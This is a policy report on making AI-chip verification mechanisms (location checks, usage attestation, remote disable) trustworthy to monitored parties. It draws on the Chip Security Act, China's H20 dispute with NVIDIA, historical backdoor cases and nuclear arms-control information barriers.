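# Making AI verification mechanisms trustworthy to the party being monitored

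## The three mechanisms and the two assurances they must give

AI verification mechanisms are technical features and procedures that let one party check where another party keeps its AI chips and what it does with them. AI chips, also called GPUs or accelerators, are the specialised processors that train and run AI systems. Three mechanisms recur in current proposals. Location verification checks that a chip is in the country or region its owner declared. Usage attestation has the hardware produce signed evidence of what software or workload ran on it. Remote disable is any feature that lets a distant party stop or slow a chip, by sending a command or withholding a licence.

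The monitoring party is the state, firm or body that does the checking. The monitored party is the state or firm whose chips or data centres it checks. Arms-control specialists call the monitored party the host, and computer scientists call it the prover.

Chips attract this attention because they are easier to govern than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and anyone with the right instruments can count the operations a chip performs.

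### Who wants to check, and whom

Export-control enforcers have the most immediate use for these mechanisms. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but a chip can pass through several distributors and resellers before anyone switches it on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme to ship servers illegally to China and put non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in their place. A cryptographic reply from a powered-on chip would have been much harder to fake.

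The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to come with some means of verifying whether anyone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and in November it was a candidate for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says staff at NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, told him privately the company could implement them. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The service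 lets them show the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

People designing possible international agreements on AI want the same tools for a different reason. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for such agreements or for verifying them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four include verification features on the chip, and six include either a kill switch or a licence that the chip needs to keep working.

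Export controls and a treaty would place different parties under monitoring. The version of the Chip Security Act in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the defence bill, would not apply to chips inside the United States, so the monitored parties would be foreign buyers, especially cloud firms. Under a treaty, each signatory would check the others, and American AI developers would have a rival's instruments next to their own chips. A government that designs a mechanism to monitor its competitors may therefore later have to accept the same mechanism at home.

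### Hashes, signatures, firmware and the root of trust

All three mechanisms rely on a few tools from computer security. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or message. Any change to the input changes the fingerprint, and nobody can recover the input from the fingerprint unless the input is easy to guess. A party can therefore hand over a hash today, keep the data private for now, and later prove that it has not altered the data. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

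A public-key signature shows who sent a message. The sender holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact message, but cannot forge the sender's signature. The message itself stays readable to everyone.

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip, beneath anything the owner installs. The maker can change a chip's behaviour after sale by issuing a firmware update, and a well-protected chip accepts only updates signed by the maker. It should also refuse to return to an older version with known flaws. NVIDIA's H100 appears to have this roll-back protection, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the protection's current form is probably not secure enough for treaty use.

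The root of trust is the component and secret key on which all of a device's signed statements depend. When an AI chip starts, it hashes its firmware and signs the hashes with a protected key. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes the signed hashes as proof a remote party can verify without trusting the server around the chip. Anyone who copies the secret key, or can certify a false one, can produce statements that look just as genuine. Anyone who holds the key that signs firmware can change what the chip does after an inspection.

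### What leaves the chip and what can enter it

The best-developed form of location verification measures delay. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a question containing a fresh random number, the chip signs it and replies, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the question comes from a chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The signal leaving the chip is the signed reply and its time of arrival, and the command entering it is the request to answer.

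Avellar and Grunewald report a working but rudimentary prototype on H100 chips. They estimate that firmware development would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In their plan, the chip makers run the servers and use a firmware update to give chips the ability to answer pings. For the monitored party, the update deserves more scrutiny than the ping, because it can alter far more than that ability.

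Usage attestation already exists in a limited form. In Fleet Intelligence, as NVIDIA describes it, a program on the customer's server collects measurements from the GPU daily or on request. The GPU signs them with certificates that depend on NVIDIA's root of trust, and an NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The server receives a request for evidence, and NVIDIA states that the program is read-only and does not change the server's configuration. The server sends out the signed evidence and, because the service also monitors hardware health, a stream of readings on power, temperature, utilisation and errors.

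The attestation confirms that the chip is genuine and that its configuration matches a known-good state, but it doesn't show whether the chip trained a model or answered customers' questions. Proposals for determining this would have the chip log traces of its activity or count its operations. H100 chips already have counters for operations and memory accesses, but these are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them a weak basis for checks on an adversary. Tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, by the estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter.

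Foster's original 2025 plan is an example of remote disable. Reuters reported that he wanted rules to stop AI chips from booting if they lacked a proper licence under export controls. Ansari describes one way to build this feature. Up to 10,000 security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would be spread across the chip and control its essential functions. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each block would hold an allowance of computation that runs down with use, and a licence signed by the right authority would top it up. The public keys for checking those signatures would be stored in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture.

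Here the chip receives a licence, and it may need to send out only a random number to which the licence must correspond. The chip's owner can use a firewall to block a shutdown command but not to stop a licence from expiring, so the remote party can stop the chip by not sending a new one. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, but that wording does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring one.

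### Two assurances that pull against each other

The monitoring party must know that the results it receives are genuine, and the monitored party must know that the equipment reveals nothing beyond what both sides agreed to. Arms-control specialists call the first assurance authentication and the second certification. If a chip can receive commands, the monitored party must also know that nothing enters it except what both sides agreed to.

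The conflict between these needs is older than AI. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States held early in the Cold War that promises to disarm without adequate control were empty gestures, while the Soviet Union held that verification of military activities without disarmament amounted to espionage. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States later worked on the technical side of this conflict. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes "two mutually distrusting (and presumed deceitful) parties" who must both trust a single data-collection system.

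Suppose state A builds a sealed box to sit in state B's data centre, measure something about the chips there, and send home one word a day, either "compliant" or "violation". A seals the case so that B cannot alter the parts, and encrypts the message so that B cannot replace it. A now has good reason to believe the result, but B has a locked object in one of its most sensitive buildings, sending messages that B cannot read. The box may contain a radio, and the encrypted message may carry part of a valuable AI model as well as the daily word. B cannot find out without opening the case, and once B does, A can no longer rule out that B swapped a component or copied the key.

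A can solve part of this simply by signing the message instead of encrypting it. B can then read the word "compliant" but still cannot forge it. The contents of the box are a harder problem. Nuclear inspectors spent decades working on it with information barriers, which release only an agreed answer from a sensitive measurement.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) requires one device to give both assurances. The device is a gateway that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and record hashes of the traffic. The monitored party must not be able to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, either in unused fields of network messages or in the timing of those messages. The monitoring party must receive only the hashes, and the monitored party needs confirmation of this.

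### Secure, harmless and checkably harmless

Discussions of these mechanisms often conflate three properties. A mechanism is secure if those with a motive to defeat it cannot easily do so unnoticed. Ansari argues that the standard for security should be evidence of tampering, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than absolute protection. A mechanism is harmless if it does and reveals only what the parties agreed to. It is checkably harmless if the monitored party can establish this from evidence it gathers itself, without taking the word of the maker or the monitoring party.

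A mechanism can be secure but harmful, like a well-made listening device, or harmless but insecure, like a location check that anyone can fool with a copied key. People more often confuse being harmless with being verifiably harmless. In December 2025 NVIDIA stated that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways to reach or control a device that bypass its normal protections). The statement may well be true, but it gave Chinese regulators, who had questioned the company that summer about its H20 chip, nothing they could test.

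Fleet Intelligence goes further because NVIDIA publishes the source code of the program that runs on the customer's server. Customers can read it, or write sample output to their own disk to see what the program collects. They can therefore check that layer, but the code does not reveal how the chip's firmware behaves, and the evidence still depends on NVIDIA's keys and verdict. Huizenga's amendment has a similar limit. It directs the Commerce Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when requiring enhanced mechanisms, but the monitoring government still judges the harm.

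Cankaya and colleagues aim for the stronger property. Their design sends the hashes out over an optical fibre, where a passive splitter, which contains no processor, diverts a copy of the light to the monitored party. The monitored party computes the same hashes from its own records and compares them with the copy. Extra data in the hash stream would show up as a mismatch, and a separate stage re-times the messages so that their spacing carries no hidden signal. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The device is still only a design, and the researchers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

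Documents that let the monitored party search for a backdoor also let it search for weaknesses to exploit, so the mechanism must stay secure after full disclosure of its design, relying on keys and physical measurement instead. A monitoring party that keeps the design secret risks having the other side refuse to install the mechanism, which would leave it with no evidence at all. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes what states might do if they do not trust chip monitoring. They could demand full visibility into every workload, which is far more intrusive, or power the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, which gives up the chips' economic value.

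Because firmware can be updated, the parties have to maintain checkable harmlessness over time. If the monitored party examines a chip in January and the maker loads new signed firmware in February, the January findings no longer describe the chip. The monitored party needs the hash of each version before it runs, a way to confirm that only that version is on the chip, and the right to refuse an update until it has inspected the new code.

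## What the monitored party fears, and when it has been right

The fullest public complaint from a monitored party concerns the H20, an AI chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to stay under US export limits. Chinese regulators made the complaint in July 2025, before any law required chip makers to add a location check, in response to what members of Congress said they wanted to build.

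### The H20 dispute

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Huizenga, Foster and other members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. That month Foster told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in NVIDIA's products, and in the same interview he proposed the start-up lock for unlicensed chips. The Chip Security Act contained no such lock, but Chinese officials had little reason to treat tracking and the lock as separate proposals, because one of the bill's sponsors was promoting both. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification on advanced chips.

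The Trump administration had by then reversed an effective ban on selling the H20 to China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the chip was not advanced and that selling it would help curb Huawei, NVIDIA's main Chinese rival. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that makers of foreign chips and devices might have built in backdoors that let them switch on microphones or collect data. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

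The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July and told it to explain the H20 chip's security risks and submit supporting material. It said it did so because US lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and because unnamed American AI experts had said that NVIDIA's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. The CAC cited no test of an H20 and did not say what proof would satisfy it.

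A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, but Geopolitechs noted that it could lead to a formal cybersecurity review. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, failed such a review in May 2023, seven weeks after the review opened. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and companies the ruling did not cover also became wary of them.

NVIDIA answered the same day that its chips have no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). NVIDIA's longer August statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, likens a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts optional software that the user controls and lists independent validation among the marks of good security, but it does not name a validator or a test for the H20.

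Beijing then discouraged purchases without announcing a ban. Over several weeks the authorities sent notices to a range of firms, warning most strongly against using the H20 for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the CAC went further with the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI. It told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

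The dispute shifted to the more powerful H200 after Washington approved its sale. In January 2026 The Decoder (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy it for commercial use, but not the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure or state-owned enterprises. Later in the year American licences were in place, but a Chinese ban on deployment held up deliveries, according to Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*. Then, in November, NVIDIA itself stopped selling the licensed chips to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes its new chair, Harvey Jones, on the "national security dynamics" changing the company's market.

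### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill that helped start the dispute has become milder since 2025. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require security mechanisms on exported chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year, as Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out. Huizenga's text of June 2026 keeps the one-year limit and defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include any of these:

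- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements that all the chips are still in place, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable
- a ping from a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce judges able to show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination

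The Commerce Department would choose among the options and could set different rules for different regions and buyers. A cloud company in Malaysia therefore can't tell from the bill whether to expect a firmware update, an annual visit or a form.

The bill's supporters stress that Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing that would stop a chip from working outside a set area, new hardware for location checks, or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that a check based on delay needs no backdoor or kill switch and does not reveal a chip's exact location or expose the data on it.

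Other provisions give a foreign buyer more reason for concern. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and could require anyone in the supply chain to provide this information. It would also have to reassess the mechanisms two years after the law takes effect and then annually for three years, and could impose "enhanced" ones afterwards. The 2025 version required Commerce to impose enhancements it found appropriate, while the current text only permits it to. This gives buyers some relief, but they cannot predict what they will have to accept.

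The Commerce Department would have few people to run all this. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), assumes ten additional staff and $12 million of spending through 2031 for writing rules, processing licences and reporting to Congress. Chip makers and cloud companies would probably have to do most of the checking, so a foreign buyer would mainly deal with its supplier.

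### The industry's objections and the bill's progress

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups urged the House committee to reconsider what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards first, and argued that the measures might cost too much and still fail. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, pointed in reply to the H100 prototypes. It called the demand for validation at global scale a Catch-22, because only deployment could provide that validation. *Chip Wall* (2026), a law-journal note by Shao, objects to the tracking requirement on cybersecurity grounds.

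According to Transformer, the industry also worries that foreign governments may come to distrust any American chip with a monitoring feature, however harmless, and turn to Huawei. This worry is harder for the bill's supporters to answer with engineering alone, because a working prototype shows that the check works but does not reassure the buyer.

The argument that chip-tracking mandates are infeasible has weakened since 12 November 2026, when MIT Technology Review reported Foster's account that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him such mandates were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The evidence is one congressman's memory of a conversation, but it is plausible because the CAIS Action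 Fund quotes NVIDIA as having called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

The CAC's complaint was largely correct that tracking technology was mature, since the chips already held the keys they needed to prove their identity and researchers had demonstrated the check. Its claim about remote shutdown has much less support. Foster wanted such a feature, but no public evidence shows that the H20 had one.

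On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and Bloomberg expected the text within days. One of the other two would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The same day Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

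The Act is not yet law, but its chances are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), the head of one advocacy group put the odds that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, verified before the chip could connect.

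### The cases behind the suspicion

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF used internal intelligence histories to reveal that the CIA and West Germany's BND had secretly bought the company in 1970. The BND left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018. Engineers from the US National Security Agency (NSA) had helped rig the machines so that their output looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA to break it. Friendly governments could get secure models, while others got the weak ones.

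Several Crypto AG customers suspected that its machines were compromised. Iran arrested a company salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing of the scheme. During the Falklands war of 1982, Argentina became convinced that its machines had exposed its communications. It was right, but when a company representative flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an older speech scrambler, Argentina made the mistake of believing him and went on buying. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG.

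A skilled person with access to the design could nevertheless find and fix the weakness. In the 1970s a Crypto AG engineer repaired Syria's machines without permission, the NSA found that it could no longer read Syrian traffic, and the company dismissed him. But a customer who tested one of the secure models would have learned nothing about the rigged ones. Similarly, a monitored party would need to inspect the actual AI chips it will run.

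In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but had a publicly acknowledged backdoor so that the police could listen with legal authority. Each chip had its own key, and two US government agencies would each hold half. With every call the chip sent a short block of data from which anyone holding both halves could recover the key to that conversation. The NSA had designed the cipher and kept it secret, so buyers could not examine it. Few wanted the chip, and the government gave it up within a few years.

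Clipper's best-known flaw hurt the police, although NVIDIA cited the chip in its August statement as proof that backdoors help attackers. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that the receiving chip checked the block of data with a checksum only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then hold an encrypted call that the police could not read. Clipper gave neither of the assurances that a mechanism must give. The monitoring party could not rely on it, and users could not confirm how the cipher worked or control the keys.

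The better example of an outsider taking over a monitoring feature comes from Greece. In 2004 and 2005, intruders activated the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The equipment's maker had built these functions for lawful police use. Vodafone Greece had not bought the software for managing them, so its staff could not easily notice that they were running.

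The newest case involves AI hardware directly. On 13 August 2025, two weeks after the CAC summoned NVIDIA, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro AI servers that they thought likely to reach China illegally. Reuters's anonymous sources described devices on the boxes, in the packaging and, in one 2024 case, inside the servers. The BIS usually took part.

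The trackers don't support the charge against the H20, because they sat beside the chips rather than in them. The shipments were suspected of being smuggled, and law enforcement agencies have hidden trackers in suspicious freight for decades. But the trackers do show that American agencies will secretly tamper with computer hardware on its way to a buyer. The NSA had already gone further, according to a 2010 document leaked by Edward Snowden, which describes staff intercepting network equipment, implanting beacons in it and sending it on to the target. So a chip could leave the factory as designed and have something added before it arrives.

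These cases make it reasonable to suspect a foreign supplier, especially when its government wants access, but they are not evidence that any particular chip has a backdoor.

### Was the complaint about security?

Beijing's complaint also suited its industrial policy. China wants its own chip makers to replace NVIDIA, and the state-security ministry named Chinese chips as the remedy in its warning. According to Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, the CAC's order on the RTX Pro 6000D came days after another Chinese regulator found that NVIDIA had broken antitrust law. In January 2026 officials were considering a quota requiring H200 buyers to also buy a share of Chinese chips. A news-agency report carried by LexisNexis described the government as balancing demand for the H200 against the domestic industry's needs.

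The complaint can also be read as a bargaining move. The summons came during trade talks and soon after the American remarks that had embarrassed Beijing. It asked for explanations without committing the CAC to any finding, so the regulator could drop the matter or open a formal review, depending on how the talks went.

Some evidence points to real concern about security. The ministry's warning preceded the summons by ten days. The H20 notices were strongest for government and security work, and the January plan for the H200 made nearly the same distinction. A government that cared only about Huawei's sales would have had little reason to let private companies buy a foreign chip while refusing it to the army. Even the quota may have a security purpose, because it limits the damage if someone switches off the imported chips, though it does nothing about a backdoor in them.

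The most likely explanation is that some users are barred from ever using the chips for security reasons, while industrial policy limits how many everyone else may buy. More evidence would help separate the two motives.

| What to watch | If security is the main concern | If industry or bargaining is the main concern |
|---|---|---|
| The proof regulators ask for | They publish a test or name a laboratory | They ask for "materials" and never say what would suffice |
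| The effect of new evidence | Restrictions ease after a successful inspection | Restrictions stay the same whatever inspectors find |
| Timing | Restrictions follow new features, flaws or firmware | Restrictions follow domestic chip output or trade talks |
| Other products | Regulators hold Chinese and other foreign chips to the same test | Only the American market leader has to pass |

The first row would be the easiest to try. NVIDIA or the US government could ask the CAC to state in advance what evidence would settle its concerns, and then provide it. If the CAC refused to name any test, that would be fairly strong evidence of another motive, but not conclusive, since a regulator may also fear that publishing a test would help someone design a backdoor to pass it.

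If the concern is about security, good design can give regulators grounds to accept a chip that they now have grounds to refuse. It could let them choose sample chips at random, read every message a chip sends, and approve each firmware version before it runs.

If China objects in order to protect its chip makers, no concession on design will open its market. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who expect American pressure to speed up the move to domestic chips. A design that buyers can check would still be worthwhile, because the Chip Security Act is aimed largely at buyers in other countries, through which smuggled chips pass. Those buyers have heard the Chinese objections and can judge the evidence for themselves. If China objects in order to bargain, the two sides can trade design terms, such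 as a ban on remote disabling or equal inspection rights.

### Six fears a design must answer

1. Theft of secrets. Equipment that observes a chip's work could also carry away AI models, training methods or customers' data. Crypto AG's owners read their customers' secrets for decades, and American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to gather information of its own. Usage attestation and on-site audits raise this fear most, because they come closest to the work itself.

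2. Locating facilities for attack. A list of where every advanced chip is and who uses it would help an enemy choose targets for bombs, sabotage or hacking. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep such a list. A ping narrows a chip's position only to a region, but an audit or a registry entry can give the street address.

3. Sudden denial of service. Washington stopped H20 sales and allowed them again within months. A sales ban leaves the chips already in a data centre running, whereas remote disable would extend the same political decision to all of them at once. Hospitals, banks or an army might depend on those chips by then.

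4. Hidden functions. The monitored party may examine everything it receives and still miss something, in a chip with tens of billions of transistors and firmware that it cannot read. The sample it tests may also differ from the units it later buys, as Crypto AG's models did, or someone may alter the hardware in transit.

5. Later expansion of purpose. In August 2025 NVIDIA defended software that the user controls and may decline. It presented Fleet Intelligence that December as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips, and within a year announced that it would be compulsory for foreign neoclouds. A buyer who accepts a location check today has some reason to expect "enhanced" mechanisms, or a licence to operate, on the same chips later.

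6. Exploitation by third parties. Criminals, a rogue employee or another government could steal the keys or take over the feature, as the intruders in Athens did. The monitoring party has the same interest in preventing this. Remote disable carries the worst version of the risk, because one stolen key might stop chips in many countries.

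## How nuclear inspectors built instruments that both sides could accept

Long before anyone proposed checking AI chips, weapons laboratories in the United States, Russia and Britain were working on how to keep an inspector's equipment from collecting secrets. They wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that a closed container held a nuclear warhead, or the plutonium from one, without learning anything about its design.

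### An object whose radiation is secret

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow largely avoided this problem. *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* (Bonin, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) explains that the treaties counted delivery vehicles, such as missiles and bombers, as a stand-in for deployed warheads. Inspectors under New START, the 2010 treaty, used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear (MacArthur, *Warhead Confirmation*, 2014). That check reveals no secrets, because the expected reading is natural background radiation.

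Confirming that a warhead is present is much harder. Each isotope of plutonium and uranium emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a gamma spectrum (a count of the rays at each energy) identifies the material. Neutron counts help show how much of it there is. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a history by the British verification group VERTIC (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo), reports that British scientists measured their own country's warheads in the early 2000s and concluded that someone might reverse-engineer design information from such raw data. Giving the data to an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons could also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

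The parties must also agree on what counts as a warhead. They can record the radiation signature of an item that both sides accept as genuine and compare later items with this template, or they can check a short list of attributes, such as whether the object contains more than a set mass of plutonium. Nicholas, MacArthur and Budlong Sylvester describe the trade-off in *Arms Control, Disarmament Verification and Authentication*. A template can prove that an item is unchanged, but it is probably secret, and a cheat has to fool the system only once, when the parties record the template. Attributes can be public, but they are not very specific, so a lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the set mass would pass even if it had never been in a bomb.

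The reason for choosing an attribute must also be public, or the choice itself reveals secret information. American designers could set a mass threshold of 500 grams because the US government had already declassified the fact that every plutonium pit (the core of a warhead) in its arsenal contains at least that much.

### From the detector to the light

The laboratories' answer was the information barrier, which lets out only an agreed result. A well-documented example is the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, which American laboratories showed to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in August 2000. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, describes its parts, and the signal passed through them in this order:

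1. The operators put the closed container into a shielded enclosure with two gamma-ray detectors and a neutron counter. A mechanical iris on each gamma detector kept the count rate the same whatever the object was.
2. Shielded cables carried the signals to small computers, each of which processed only the data for its own measurements. The computers ran fixed software from read-only chips and kept the measurements in memory that went blank without power.
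3. Another small computer, the computational block, combined the results and compared them with the agreed thresholds.
4. Only the outcomes crossed a data barrier to the display outside, as a red or green light for each attribute.
5. Switches monitored the enclosure. If anyone opened it, or brought in a classified item in the wrong way, a watchdog circuit cut the power and erased the measurements.

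The six attributes were the presence of plutonium, a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 (which marks weapons-grade material), a mass above 500 grams, the age of the plutonium since chemical separation, the absence of plutonium oxide, and symmetry to within 15%. The measurement took about an hour.

The designers also had to prevent leaks by unintended routes. The Sandia presentation *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) calls for tests of radio emissions, sound and high-frequency signals on cables. It also gives an example of a side channel, which is a leak through a by-product of the device's operation. A short counting time would indicate a stronger radiation source, so an instrument that stops once it has enough data reveals something about the warhead even if its light is always green. Running every measurement for the same fixed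 time would close that leak.

### Who handles the equipment last

The monitoring party must authenticate the equipment, which for Tolk means verifying that it works as specified and that nobody has tampered with it. The monitored party must certify that the equipment leaks no secrets. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, note that the monitored party wants total confidence, while the accepted definition of authentication requires only "appropriate" confidence. In their view, this does not put the monitoring party at a disadvantage, because under a reciprocal treaty the roles reverse at the next visit, which discourages abuse, and because either party can veto a design it does not trust.

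Ten of the 14 design principles that the Los Alamos team lists serve both parties' purposes. Both parties want a simple, modular device with no unnecessary functions, and documentation good enough for an outsider to build a copy. Neither will accept a "black box" that the other side supplies. Only the monitored party needs the device to hold no secrets when it is switched off. The monitoring party cares much more about seals that show tampering, because the equipment stays in a building that the monitored party controls.

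The conflict is mostly over who has the equipment to itself just before the measurement. The monitored party can use that time to install a part that makes the device always show a passing result, and the monitoring party can use it to install a recorder. Each therefore wants the final private inspection, and they cannot both have it. The monitoring party cannot inspect the device privately afterwards either, because the monitored party will not release it once it has measured a secret object.

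Testing the device in front of both parties is not enough. Tolk warns that performance tests will not detect a hidden switch, which makes the equipment work correctly in tests and give altered results in real use. For example, a rigged instrument could pass every trial with a reference source, then show green for anything once an operator has held a door open for exactly seven seconds.

### Joint design and random choice

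MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that gives each party a final inspection, but of different copies of the instrument. The parties develop the design together, and the monitored party certifies several identical copies. The monitoring party then picks one at random for the visit and one or more others to take home, where it can take them apart and compare them with the agreed design. Both parties keep the remaining copies under joint seal as spares. They test the chosen instrument together before using it. The monitored party has certified whichever unit does the measuring, and it could not know in advance which units the monitoring party would dismantle.

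To see how much protection this gives, suppose the monitoring party uses one of ten copies and dismantles three others, and that dismantling always exposes a rigged unit. If the monitored party rigs one copy, there is a 10% chance that this copy is used for the measurement. Rigging two gives the monitored party its best chance of cheating undetected, about 13%, but also a 53% chance that at least one rigged unit is among the three dismantled, and rigging all ten guarantees discovery.

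Dismantling an instrument may not reveal everything hidden in it. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues discuss hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to an integrated circuit, in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), a workshop volume from the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management. Researchers had shown that a manufacturer could alter a chip below the level of the transistor by changing its doping (the impurities that set its electrical behaviour). At the time, inspection could not reliably detect such changes. Other Trojans might respond only to a particular temperature, which a laboratory might never reproduce.

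Custody of the copies is another weak point. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010) argue in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection changes the authentication problem without solving it. The monitoring party gains time and privacy to examine one copy, but the findings apply to the copy in use only if nobody has altered either one since the selection. That is hard to guarantee for a large machine deep inside another country. MacArthur and colleagues suggest building the instrument from modules small enough to ship home, though not so small that inspectors lose track of them.

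Tolk also recommends that the parties buy hardware and software, including the compilers that turn source code into working programs, anonymously where they can, so that an adversary does not know which items to alter. They should keep a "golden copy" from a trusted channel and compare other parts with it by eye, X-ray and microscope.

### What the laboratories built

The Trilateral Initiative of 1996–2002 was an effort by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, to let the agency verify plutonium from dismantled weapons. Cliff and colleagues describe how the parties narrowed and simplified the task by choosing to accept classified forms of the material without trying to prove that they came from a warhead. American laboratories showed a prototype that checked three attributes of the material in June 1999, but the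 United States did not certify it for secret items and nobody authenticated it.

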